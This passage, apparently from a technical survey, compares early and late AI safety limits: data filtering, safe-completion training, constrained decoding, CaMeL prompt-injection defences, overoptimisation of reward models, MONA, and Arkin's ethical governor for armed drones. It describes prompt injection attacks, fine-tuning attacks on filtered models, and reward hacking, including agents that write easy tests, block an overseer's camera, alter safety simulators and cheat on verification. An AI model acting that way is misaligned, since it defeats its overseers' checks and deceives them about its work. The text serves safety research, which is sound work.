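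Ten thousand training steps isn't much computing for a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good data would be harder to get, because the fairly harmless dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to create. They don't know how much data a real attacker would need.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them. The team wrote 1,000 questions and asked each one with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when the passage was in the prompt. An agent with web search might find such a passage by itself, although a person could then usually find it too. A second method, circuit breaking, trains the model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous topics. It made models much worse at using the passages and worked well alongside filtering, but no combination withstood every attack in the study.

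This weakness can also be useful. A company that runs its own model could give vetted biologists access to a database of sensitive papers and withhold it from everyone else, so the same filtered model could serve both groups.

### How much knowledge does a filter remove?

Anthropic's first public results were more modest. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They report that this cut harmful knowledge by 33%, with no significant loss in general knowledge, prose or code. Guessing would score 25% on the dangerous questions. Filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing 2.9 of the 8.7 points the unfiltered model scored above guessing. The company described the model's size only as "medium" and left resistance to fine-tuning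 for later work.

The same experiment showed how hard it is to choose a filter. A large model prompted with a written policy was the best of six classifiers at sorting artificial test documents. But when the team used it as a second stage, after a smaller classifier, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

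Removing whole documents can also discard a long, otherwise harmless article because of one dangerous paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous field and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance, while their biology scores dropped only slightly.

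Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models. This is encouraging because commercial models are larger still, but the trend may not continue, and weapons knowledge may be harder to separate than medical knowledge was.

One objection to filtering is that a model may need to understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions. The model that had never seen medical tokens refused such questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford think it had learned to tell familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. But it was poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily teach it to answer questions about one and refuse the other. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost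 as often as medical ones.

The objection is stronger for behaviour than for knowledge. In earlier experiments, removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which require no special knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

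Some harmful knowledge may be impossible to separate from useful knowledge. For example, defending a computer network requires much of the same knowledge as attacking one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unsolved problem, along with the possibility that a model could work out something dangerous from harmless data. It also cites a study that found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had filtered that model's training data for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. O'Brien, *Deep Ignorance*'s lead author, has warned companies not to treat filtering as a complete solution and expects it to become less effective as models improve.

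Filtering also gives every user the same model. A company that wanted one version for vaccine laboratories and another for the public would have to train two. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes an alternative. During training, only a separate module of artificial neurons learns from virology texts, and the developer can later delete that module. With four modules, each of which can be kept or deleted, one training run yields 16 versions. In tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the data. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not what they could help someone do, and Anthropic hasn't used the method in its Claude models.

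### Rewarding helpful answers that stay safe

After a model has learned from its training text, developers train it further on how to respond. OpenAI used to train its models either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending mainly on what the user seemed to want. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that this made the models too sensitive to wording. The model o3, for example, refused a suspicious-sounding question but fully answered a more neutral question asking for the same information.

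Their alternative rewards the model for the answer it gives. A grader scores each answer for helpfulness, h, and safety, s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

r = h × s.

An answer can count as helpful even if it doesn't do what the user asked, for example if it explains the risks and suggests a lawful alternative. Suppose a user asks how car thieves work, and the grader gives these scores:

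| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Overview of common methods | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Overview with one borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The training pushes the model away from both the complete instructions and the bare refusal. In this example, it favours the borderline answer over the entirely safe one because the gain in helpfulness outweighs the small safety penalty. The reward therefore makes dangerous answers less likely but does not rule them out, and its effect depends on how heavily the grader penalises borderline answers.

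OpenAI compared the methods by training two otherwise similar models, one to refuse and the other to give safe completions. It tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. On ambiguous requests, the safe-completion model gave fewer unsafe answers. On clearly harmless or clearly malicious requests, the two were about equally safe overall, though the safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. The safe-completion model's unsafe answers tended to be less harmful than the refusal model's.

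The new model's safe answers to malicious requests scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of this gain comes from the scale, because a bare refusal gets the lowest score and adding safety advice is enough to raise it. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, also found the new model more helpful on 53% of prompts and less helpful on 30%. They rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model.

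The company then used the method in GPT-5. On biology prompts where a detailed answer could be dangerous, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 is also newer and more capable, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the training method than the comparison between matched models.

Developers can combine safe-completion training with a filter that checks the new answers. They can also keep firm refusals and improve what comes with them. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adds explanations and constructive alternatives to refusals without changing which requests the model refuses.

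### Masking words as the model writes

A language model picks one token at a time from a list of probabilities. Masking, also called constrained decoding, sets a token's probability to zero if choosing it would make an allowed text impossible. It works like a pre-shield for a learning agent, which removes unsafe moves before the agent chooses. Masking avoids generating complete answers only to reject them, but it can change which allowed answer the model gives.

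Suppose a model recommends a dessert in two words. It starts with "apple" or "almond", each 50% of the time. After "apple" it writes "pie" 60% of the time and "cake" 40%. After "almond" it writes "cake" 90% of the time and "tart" 10%. The restaurant serves all of these except almond cake, and the model may recommend only what is on the menu.

If the system rejects finished answers and tries again, it discards almond cake, which makes up 45% of the answers, and every other dessert becomes about 1.8 times as likely. If it instead masks words that can't lead to anything on the menu, both first words are still allowed, so the model starts with "almond" half the time and must then write "tart".

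| Dessert | No rule | Reject and retry | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple pie | 30% | 54.5% | 30% |
| Apple cake | 20% | 36.4% | 20% |
| Almond tart | 5% | 9.1% | 50% |
| Almond cake | 45% | 0% | 0% |

Retries and masking both enforce the rule perfectly, but masking makes a rare recommendation the most common one. If the customer is allergic to almonds and the rule covers only the menu, 9% of recommendations after the rule takes effect are harmful with retries, compared with 50% with masking.

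To match the results of rejection, the decoder would have to multiply the probability of each next word by c, the chance that the model would then finish with an allowed answer. "Apple" and "almond" each have a probability of 0.5, but c is 1 for "apple" and 0.1 for "almond". The weights are therefore 0.5 and 0.05, and the model should start with "almond" 9% of the time. Masking treats every c above zero as if it were 1. Calculating c exactly is usually impractical, because it depends on everything the model might write next.

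*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar distortion in a real model. The researchers asked Mixtral, an open-weight model, for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, and about 90% of its outputs did. They then allowed only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1. With masking, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1. Whenever the model started with 0, the mask forced it to output 00000.

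Their remedy starts with masking and records how much probability lay on forbidden continuations, so its estimates of c improve with each sample. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with rejection and records which beginnings have proved invalid, so the model never generates them again. This gives exactly the same probabilities as plain rejection with fewer wasted attempts.

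Masking suits rules about form, such as "choose an item from this list" or "write a valid date". *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that masking doesn't guarantee that the output is correct in meaning or that the model ever finishes writing. A mask that blocks dangerous medical advice would be hard to write, because almost any opening words could lead to either good or bad advice.

### Fixing an agent's plan before it reads anything

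An AI agent often has to read emails, web pages or files that strangers wrote. In a prompt injection, one of these texts contains instructions meant to take control of the agent. A filter may miss these instructions, so some designers limit what the agent can do even if it tries to follow them.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes several designs, all meant to stop untrusted text from triggering any consequential action after an agent has read it. In the simplest design, the agent picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results. For example, a customer-service bot might be able only to send a link to the last order or to the password page.

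A more flexible agent writes its plan before it reads any untrusted text. If the user says "send today's schedule to my boss", the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. Malicious text in a calendar entry can still change the content of the email, but it can't add a step or change the recipient.

Keeping untrusted text away from the model that writes the plan isn't enough if the plan uses details from that text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. In a design Willison proposed in 2023, one model writes the plan and controls the tools but never reads the email. A second model extracts the address from the email but has no tools. A hostile email can't add a step to the plan, but it can trick the second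 model into returning the attacker's address.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, closes this gap. The planning model turns the user's request into a short computer program. As the program runs, CaMeL labels every piece of data with its source and who may read it, and checks these labels against a security policy before each use of a tool. An address that came from an email is untrusted, so CaMeL can block a message to that address or ask the user to approve it. CaMeL combines an early limit on the plan with a late check on each action.

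In an evaluation in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system completed 59, with a low rate of successful attacks. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's software for the comparison, which may have affected its score. CaMeL's design probably also explains some of the unfinished tasks. An agent that must plan before it reads can't follow a request like "do whatever is on the list in my notes", because it doesn't yet know what the list contains.

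*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which agents delegate work to one another. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it separately. One agent could still pass on untrusted text as part of an instruction, which the next agent would then trust. Keeping instructions and untrusted data in separate channels between agents reduced the attack success rate to zero. It also reduced the number of tasks completed, though only modestly with the strongest models.

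When a plan is fixed in advance, software can check it for rules that a monitor watching a single run can't enforce. One such rule is that every security incident an agent opens must eventually be resolved or passed to a specialist. Schneider's halting monitors can't enforce this rule, and neither can CaMeL's policies, which judge each action separately. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before it starts. The plan is a program with a limited set of possible paths, so software can look for any path on which the incident stays open and send the plan back to the planning model for correction. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

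The main harm that remains is false information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally describes the two-model design. In this design, an injection can't add an action, but it can make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer. For example, if an assistant is summarising product reviews, a hostile review may get it to recommend a dangerous heater without breaking any policy.

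CaMeL also depends on people to write good policies and respond sensibly to its requests for approval. Its designers warn that users may tire of approving actions, and Willison worries that they will eventually approve everything. Looser policies reduce interruptions but leave more for an attacker to exploit. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that such systems often relax their guarantees to stay usable, and advises reviewers to examine those exceptions closely.

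### Which harms would an answer filter have missed?

The four early limits differ in how much they add to a filter that reads the finished answer:

| Early limit | Harm it can prevent that an answer filter could miss | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Weapons advice from a downloaded model that has no filter | Advice based on a paper the user supplies |
| Safe completions | An accident after a bare refusal that gave no safety warning | A dangerous answer that the grader rated safe |
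| Masking | None, if the filter enforces the same rule | Anything harmful that has a permitted form |
| CaMeL | A private file sent to an attacker with an ordinary message | A false summary of a hostile document |

Data filtering is the only one of the four likely to keep working once someone has downloaded the model. Masking and CaMeL are separate software that the new owner can leave out, and fine-tuning can usually undo trained behaviors such as safe completions. Data filtering may also help where Ball and colleagues proved that a filter on the model's answers can fail, because if a model doesn't know certain instructions, it can't hide them in an innocent-looking answer.

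Masking permits the same outputs as a filter with the same rule, but it can produce a permitted output when a system that rejects and retries would run out of attempts.

CaMeL prevents harms that depend on where information came from. The message "Here is the document you asked for" looks the same whether it is sent to Bob or to an attacker, but CaMeL records where the recipient's address came from.

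None of the four would reliably stop the business plan that Ball and colleagues imagined, which subtly leads a company to exclude certain clients. Writing it requires no rare knowledge, forbidden words or hostile document, and a grader that can't recognise the harm will reward the plan for being helpful.

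## What happens when a search is optimised against a fixed check?

A check that works well on ordinary proposals can fail when a strong search supplies the proposals. The search returns the highest-scoring option that passes. If harmful options tend to score well, those the checker wrongly passes end up near the top of the list, so the search tends to return them even if it wasn't designed to exploit the checker's mistakes.

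### Ten harmful options in a thousand

Suppose software can choose among 1,000 options, and the ten with the highest scores are harmful. The checker passes every harmless option and has a 10% chance of missing each harmful one, independently of the others. If the software proposes one option at random, it picks a harmful one 1% of the time, so a harmful option gets past the checker 0.1% of the time.

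Now suppose the software examines all 1,000 options and takes the best one that passes. The result is harmful unless the checker catches all ten, so the chance of harm is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

The checker is exactly as accurate as before, but harm is about 650 times as likely. Smaller searches, which examine a random sample of options and take the best one that passes, fall in between:

| Options examined | Chance of harm without the check | Chance of harm with the check |
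|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 65% | 9.6% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 65% |

In this example, the check offsets only a tenfold increase in search. Keeping the chance of harm from a full search below 1% would require a checker that misses no more than about one harmful option in 1,000.

The result depends on how the scores and the errors are related. If the harmful options had the lowest scores, a full search would never choose one. If the checker missed either all ten harmful options or none of them, the chance of harm would be 10%. A shield computed from a sound model has no such errors for a search to find.

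### The nearest unblocked strategy

Developers who discover a mistake in a check usually correct it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argues that a strong search will then tend to return something very similar to what they blocked. The article *Nearest unblocked strategy*, from the online reference work Arbital, illustrates this with an imaginary system whose goal is to make people happy.

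At first, the system tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, its best plan is to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. Its best plan is then to give them cocaine, and once every known drug is penalised, to invent a new one. The programmers forbid the system to force drugs on anyone, and it plans an advertising campaign to make people take heroin voluntarily. Some corrections seem to work, because the system goes back to harmless plans until it is capable enough to find new options.

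The argument applies when many similar options would serve the same goal, when there are too many options to list, and when the designers can't define exactly what they value. In noughts and crosses, a rule against playing in the centre is easy to write because no other square plays the same role. A rule against poisons is much harder to write because the word "poisonous" covers a very complicated set of molecules. People sometimes behave similarly, as when a government bans a profitable practice and companies switch to the closest legal one.

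Arbital concludes that an advanced system should choose from approved kinds of plan, rather than from every plan that nobody has forbidden yet. This limit applies early in the decision pipeline, and it is safe only if the approved kinds are narrow enough to exclude harmful plans.

A related principle is that a system should not be searching for ways around its own safeguards. Yudkowsky, in *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, advises designers to ask of every safety measure how to avoid setting the system against them. For an off switch, they should first ask how to build an agent that doesn't mind people using the switch. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* describes two ways to follow the principle. Designers can make the system's aims good enough that they would be happy for its search to succeed, or they can keep it from searching in that area. A late check is still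 useful as a backup, but if it keeps blocking attempts to get around it, the designers should look for a fault in an earlier stage.

### Do today's systems search that hard?

In a comment on the first Arbital article, a reader named Paul said people were unlikely to build a system that maximises a simple goal minus a list of penalties, because that approach looks doomed. A more practical reply is that today's systems don't search hard enough for the problem to matter. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) acknowledge in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most known cases of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend, have been harmless and fairly easy to fix.

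A model can benefit from a search without conducting one itself. Training is a search for behaviour that earns a high reward. A developer who generates 1,000 answers with a model and keeps the highest-scoring one is also searching, however simple the model is.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect on models from the GPT-3 series in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Developers often train language models with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimised answers for a small model's score and scored those answers with the large model too. As optimisation continued, the large model's score, which served as the true reward, first rose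 and then fell.

One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the small model scores highest. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, which for best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gain in true reward followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α describes the initial benefit of optimising and β describes how quickly errors in the small model reduce it. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for illustration, the gain is 0.83 for the best of 10 answers and peaks at 1.00 for the best of about 150. For the best of 60,000, it falls to 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully at 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with log d in place of the second d.

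One likely cause is that a reward model learns a pattern that holds only for ordinary answers. If longer answers are usually better in its training data, it may give its highest scores to answers so long that nobody would want them. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem. Larger language models did not over-optimise more, although the study compared only two sizes. Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to actively manipulate the reward model, so their formulas might not hold for more capable ones.

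*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The formula that described the pattern in reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, so removing the reward model does not remove the problem.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their simplified model, the gain in true reward is at most

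σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where M is the number of comparisons between answers, K is the permitted divergence from the original model, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise this limit, and it may begin to exploit the reward model's errors. With p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the highest possible gain by only 38%.

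The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gain grew roughly with √(log M), as predicted, though for the smallest reward models a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. For best-of-n sampling, K is about log n − 1, so the limit could allow a search through up to about ten times as many answers with ten times as much data.

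An experiment with agents also provides some evidence. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes how Google DeepMind gave 71 mathematics problems to 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro. The instructions forbade cheating and warned that any attempt to bypass verification would be detected. The newsletter's headline refers to "DeepMind's cheating math agents", so some agents apparently cheated despite the warning.

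Current systems therefore find errors in the checks they are optimised against, but this doesn't show that the errors are dangerous. Marklund and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that the errors could become dangerous. They consider an agent with a fixed goal that depends only on outcomes, and call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold no higher than what an agent with no knowledge of its environment could achieve.

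In one example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and changes the simulator to keep the tests passing. An agent that acted at random would probably never get a harmful change accepted, so the danger comes from the agent's competence. Programmers can fix any failure they discover, but they can't list all the possible failures in advance.

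Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the information needed to specify a safe goal grows in proportion to 1/q, where q is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. If q is one in a million, the designers need to describe roughly a million safe outcomes, because most will turn out to be unavailable.

The proof assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. This makes specification much harder than it would be if people's preferences followed simple patterns. A second version lets the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes, but Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement could still be enormous. They also show that limited optimisation can do better than none, and suggest that designers keep updating the goal as the agent works.

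### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, limit the search instead of trying to perfect the check. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for its own reward and for the rewards that follow. In their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, it gets credit only for

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing the action's actual results. An agent can still learn a long plan, provided that each step looks promising to the overseer.

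MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an undesired strategy earns a high reward only because two or more steps work together. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings, giving both the same reward for each step.

In the programming setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, then poor code that passed them. With MONA, the model earned less reward in training, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

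In the loan setting, the same model summarised an application without the applicant's nationality, then used the summary to accept or reject it. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the monitor almost never applied a penalty, yet changing an applicant's nationality greatly reduced the model's accuracy. With MONA, changing the nationality did not reduce accuracy in this way, and the model scored about as well as possible without that information.

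Training against a monitor's verdict can teach a model to hide what the monitor looks for, but the penalty was probably not the main cause here. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the results were much the same. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality.

The third setting was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and the camera would then end the task. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released data that a neural-network agent did this in 91.5% of trials with ordinary training and in none with MONA. The MONA agent did the intended task 99.9% of the time, but its approval came from a perfect forecast based on the intended behaviour, which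 no real overseer could provide.

Results were inconclusive in a further setting, where two agents bid against each other in auctions. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried to coordinate but never settled on doing so, which shows that training may not find a profitable way around the designers' intentions even when one exists.

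### Why nobody has to notice the harm

Suppose a reviewer scores the tests a model writes and cannot see that easy tests are a problem. With invented numbers, the programming setting might look like this:

| Tests | Reviewer's score | Later reward for the code | Credit in ordinary training | Credit in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Correct but easy | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

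Ordinary training favours the easy tests because it credits them with the later reward. Asking the reviewer to check every step doesn't help, because each step looks acceptable. In MONA, easy tests have no advantage, so training doesn't push the model towards them, and the reviewer prevents the harm without having to detect it.

MONA removes the reason to learn the harmful plan, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will avoid it. In the example, both kinds of test get the same credit, so a model that already preferred easy tests might keep writing them. A model could also come across a harmful plan by accident.

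MONA also doesn't prevent harm that needs only one step. The model could still write code that recognises the tests and returns stored answers if the reviewer rewarded such code. It also has an incentive to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend steps no larger than the overseer can judge accurately.

### What the method costs

The drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In a famous game of Go, AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. A MONA agent would probably not have learned that move, because the overseer would have given the move low approval. The agent can still do better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval accurately reflects the future reward an expert would earn after each action,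 a perfectly optimised MONA agent does at least as well as the expert.

Letting approval depend on real results would recover some of the lost performance but could bring back the hacking. In one version of the loan test, a frozen model completed the task after each summary, and the resulting reward served as approval. The trained model again learned to pass on the applicant's nationality.

Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the grid with one that learned from examples. The best version produced no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. This was a small pilot with 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the agent may have needed more training. An absence of hacking can also mean that an agent has learned very little.

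In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for current systems and advised developers to improve monitoring first. They saw a possible exception where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable and nobody could trust the monitor to catch them all.

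## Can ethical rules be added to a weapon as a final veto?

The choice between improving a check and limiting what reaches it also arises for armed robots. In a three-year project for the US Army Research Office, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed software to keep such robots within the laws of war. His *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009) recommended both "post facto suppression of unethical behavior" and behaviours that include ethical constraints from the start.

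*Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, describes the design's late check, the ethical governor, as largely a "bolt-on component" between the robot's controller, which proposes actions, and its actuators, which carry them out. The design's early limit is ethical behavioural control, which would build the rules into each of the robot's behaviours so that none of them proposes an unethical use of lethal force.

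### A condition for each design

An armed robot runs several behaviours at once, such as following a flight path, avoiding a hill and attacking a target. Each behaviour β responds to a stimulus s. A coordinating program combines the responses into one overt response ρ, the action the robot takes.

Arkin and Briggs (2010), in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, give a formal goal for each design. In slightly simplified notation, let U be the set of unethical lethal responses by the whole robot, and V the set of unethical lethal responses by a single behaviour. The governor must ensure that

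ρ ∉ U for every overt response ρ.

Ethical behavioural control must ensure that

βᵢ(s) ∉ V for every behaviour i and every stimulus s.

The governor's condition applies only to the robot's final actions, so the controller may propose any number of unlawful attacks as long as the robot carries out none of them. Under ethical behavioural control, the controller must not propose such attacks at all.

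The governor would still be needed alongside ethical behavioural control, because permissible responses can combine into an impermissible one, and only a check on the combined response can catch this. Suppose one behaviour's response is to release a bomb, which would hit only the target if the aircraft stayed on course. Another behaviour's response is to turn sharply to avoid a hill. Each response is acceptable alone, but if the aircraft does both at once, the bomb may land on a village.

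Arkin described the plans for ethical behavioural control as "initial thoughts" that needed more research. The project's final report lists prototypes of the governor and two other components, but not of ethical behavioural control. The published simulations are therefore evidence only about the late check.

### From a sensor reading to a strike

In an interview with Fondazione Bassetti, Arkin said the design starts with a robot that carries a weapon but may never fire it on its own decision. The designers then write down the conditions under which the laws of war forbid an attack. Finally, they add a few easily recognised situations in which the robot should fire.

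The governor's process begins with the robot's sensors, which assign each possible target to a class, such as "combatant", with a degree of certainty. Before the mission, somebody sets the minimum certainty required for an attack. If the robot is less certain than that, it may not attack, but it can move to get a better view.

Each time the controller proposes an action, software turns the sensor readings, maps and mission data into statements such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (the area where the mission allows attacks) or "the target is near a medical facility".

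The governor next compares these statements with its prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may fight). If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack. If none does, it checks for an obligation, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. If there is no obligation, it blocks the attack even if the attack would be lawful. In this respect the governor is stricter than a typical filter on a language model, which allows everything it doesn't flag.

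An attack that meets both requirements must also be proportionate, meaning the expected harm to civilians and their property must not be too great for the target's military value. The governor starts with the most effective weapon and tests the positions from which the robot could release it. It discards positions that would break a prohibition and, from the rest, selects the one with the least expected harm. If that position would still cause too much harm, the governor tries the next most effective weapon. It blocks the attack if no weapon is acceptable.

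The governor is therefore more than a veto, because it can replace a proposed strike with a less harmful one. After a refusal, the robot continues its mission, and the governor reports the reason to the robot's planner and the human operator. The planner may then propose something else, so the earlier results about repeated proposals also apply.

### Enemy soldiers at a funeral

Arkin's group tested the governor in simulations of an unmanned aircraft that patrolled a set route. The aircraft had permission to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside two kill zones. For the demonstration, the researchers set the controller to attack every enemy it identified.

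In one simulation, which Arkin and colleagues modelled loosely on a real event, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The controller proposed an attack. The soldiers were inside a kill zone and the robot had identified them with enough certainty, but the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. One of the prohibitions applies when

target identified AND target near a cultural landmark,

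so the governor blocked the attack and reported the rule responsible.

The governor binds on this harm, since the same controller would have attacked without it. However, the rule protects only the cemetery, so it would not have applied if the mourners had gathered at a farmhouse. The governor would then have had to rely on its estimate of civilian casualties, which requires the robot to recognise which mourners are civilians.

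The choice of controller also makes the governor look more useful than it might be in practice. Arkin's group expected a deployed robot's controller to have ethical constraints of its own, so a governor behind it would have fewer unlawful attacks to stop.

### A convoy, a hospital and a taxi

In another simulation, the aircraft identified an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. It carried four missiles and two bombs. The researchers invented the weapon figures for the demonstration:

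| Weapon | Chance of neutralising a small convoy | Radius of harm to civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 1 foot |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 feet |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 2,000 feet |

No prohibition applied to the convoy itself, and the order "Enemy convoys must be engaged" created an obligation to attack it. The governor then searched for a place to release a bomb. It rejected positions that would damage the hospital, because the laws of war protect hospitals. It also rejected positions that would damage the apartment building, because the harm would be too great for this target. It found a position that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it permitted the strike.

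How much harm is too much depended on the target's "military necessity", which the mission's designers rated from 1 to 5. These limits were hypothetical too:

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

The convoy's rating was 2, so the governor could permit a strike that would kill a small number of civilians. At a rating of 5, it would never reject a strike as disproportionate, although the prohibitions would still apply.

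Arkin and colleagues based this part of the design on the principle of double intention, under which an attacker must try to reduce civilian casualties as far as possible. The procedure they outlined doesn't meet that requirement, because it stops at the first weapon with an acceptable release position instead of comparing the bomb with the missiles.

That comparison could have changed the decision. On the invented figures, if the four missiles succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one neutralises the convoy is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. If the taxi was more than 20 feet from every point of impact, its occupants would have survived. A commander might still prefer the bomb's 90%, but someone should at least weigh the difference against the lives in the taxi. With a necessity rating of 1, the governor would have had to reject the bomb and test the missiles. The necessity rating,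 which somebody chose before take-off, therefore did as much to decide the outcome as the final check.

### What the governor takes as given

The governor accepts several earlier decisions without checking them. Other people or software decide who counts as a combatant, where the kill zone is, how important the target is and whether the robot must attack convoys. The same inputs matter when an officer reviews a target that current software has recommended.

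The certainty threshold, for example, removes evidence before it reaches the check. Suppose the threshold is 95% and the robot identifies 200 groups as enemy soldiers, each with exactly 95% certainty. If those figures are accurate, about ten of the groups are something else, but the rules receive the same statement, "target identified", for all 200. If the sensors are overconfident, more of the identifications will be wrong, and the rules will still receive the same statements.

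Ethical behavioural control would have the same weakness, because each behaviour responds to the same classifications. Moving the rules earlier helps only if the designers also restrict where the robot operates. For example, a robot that may fire only at incoming missiles over open sea rarely has to tell a soldier from a civilian.

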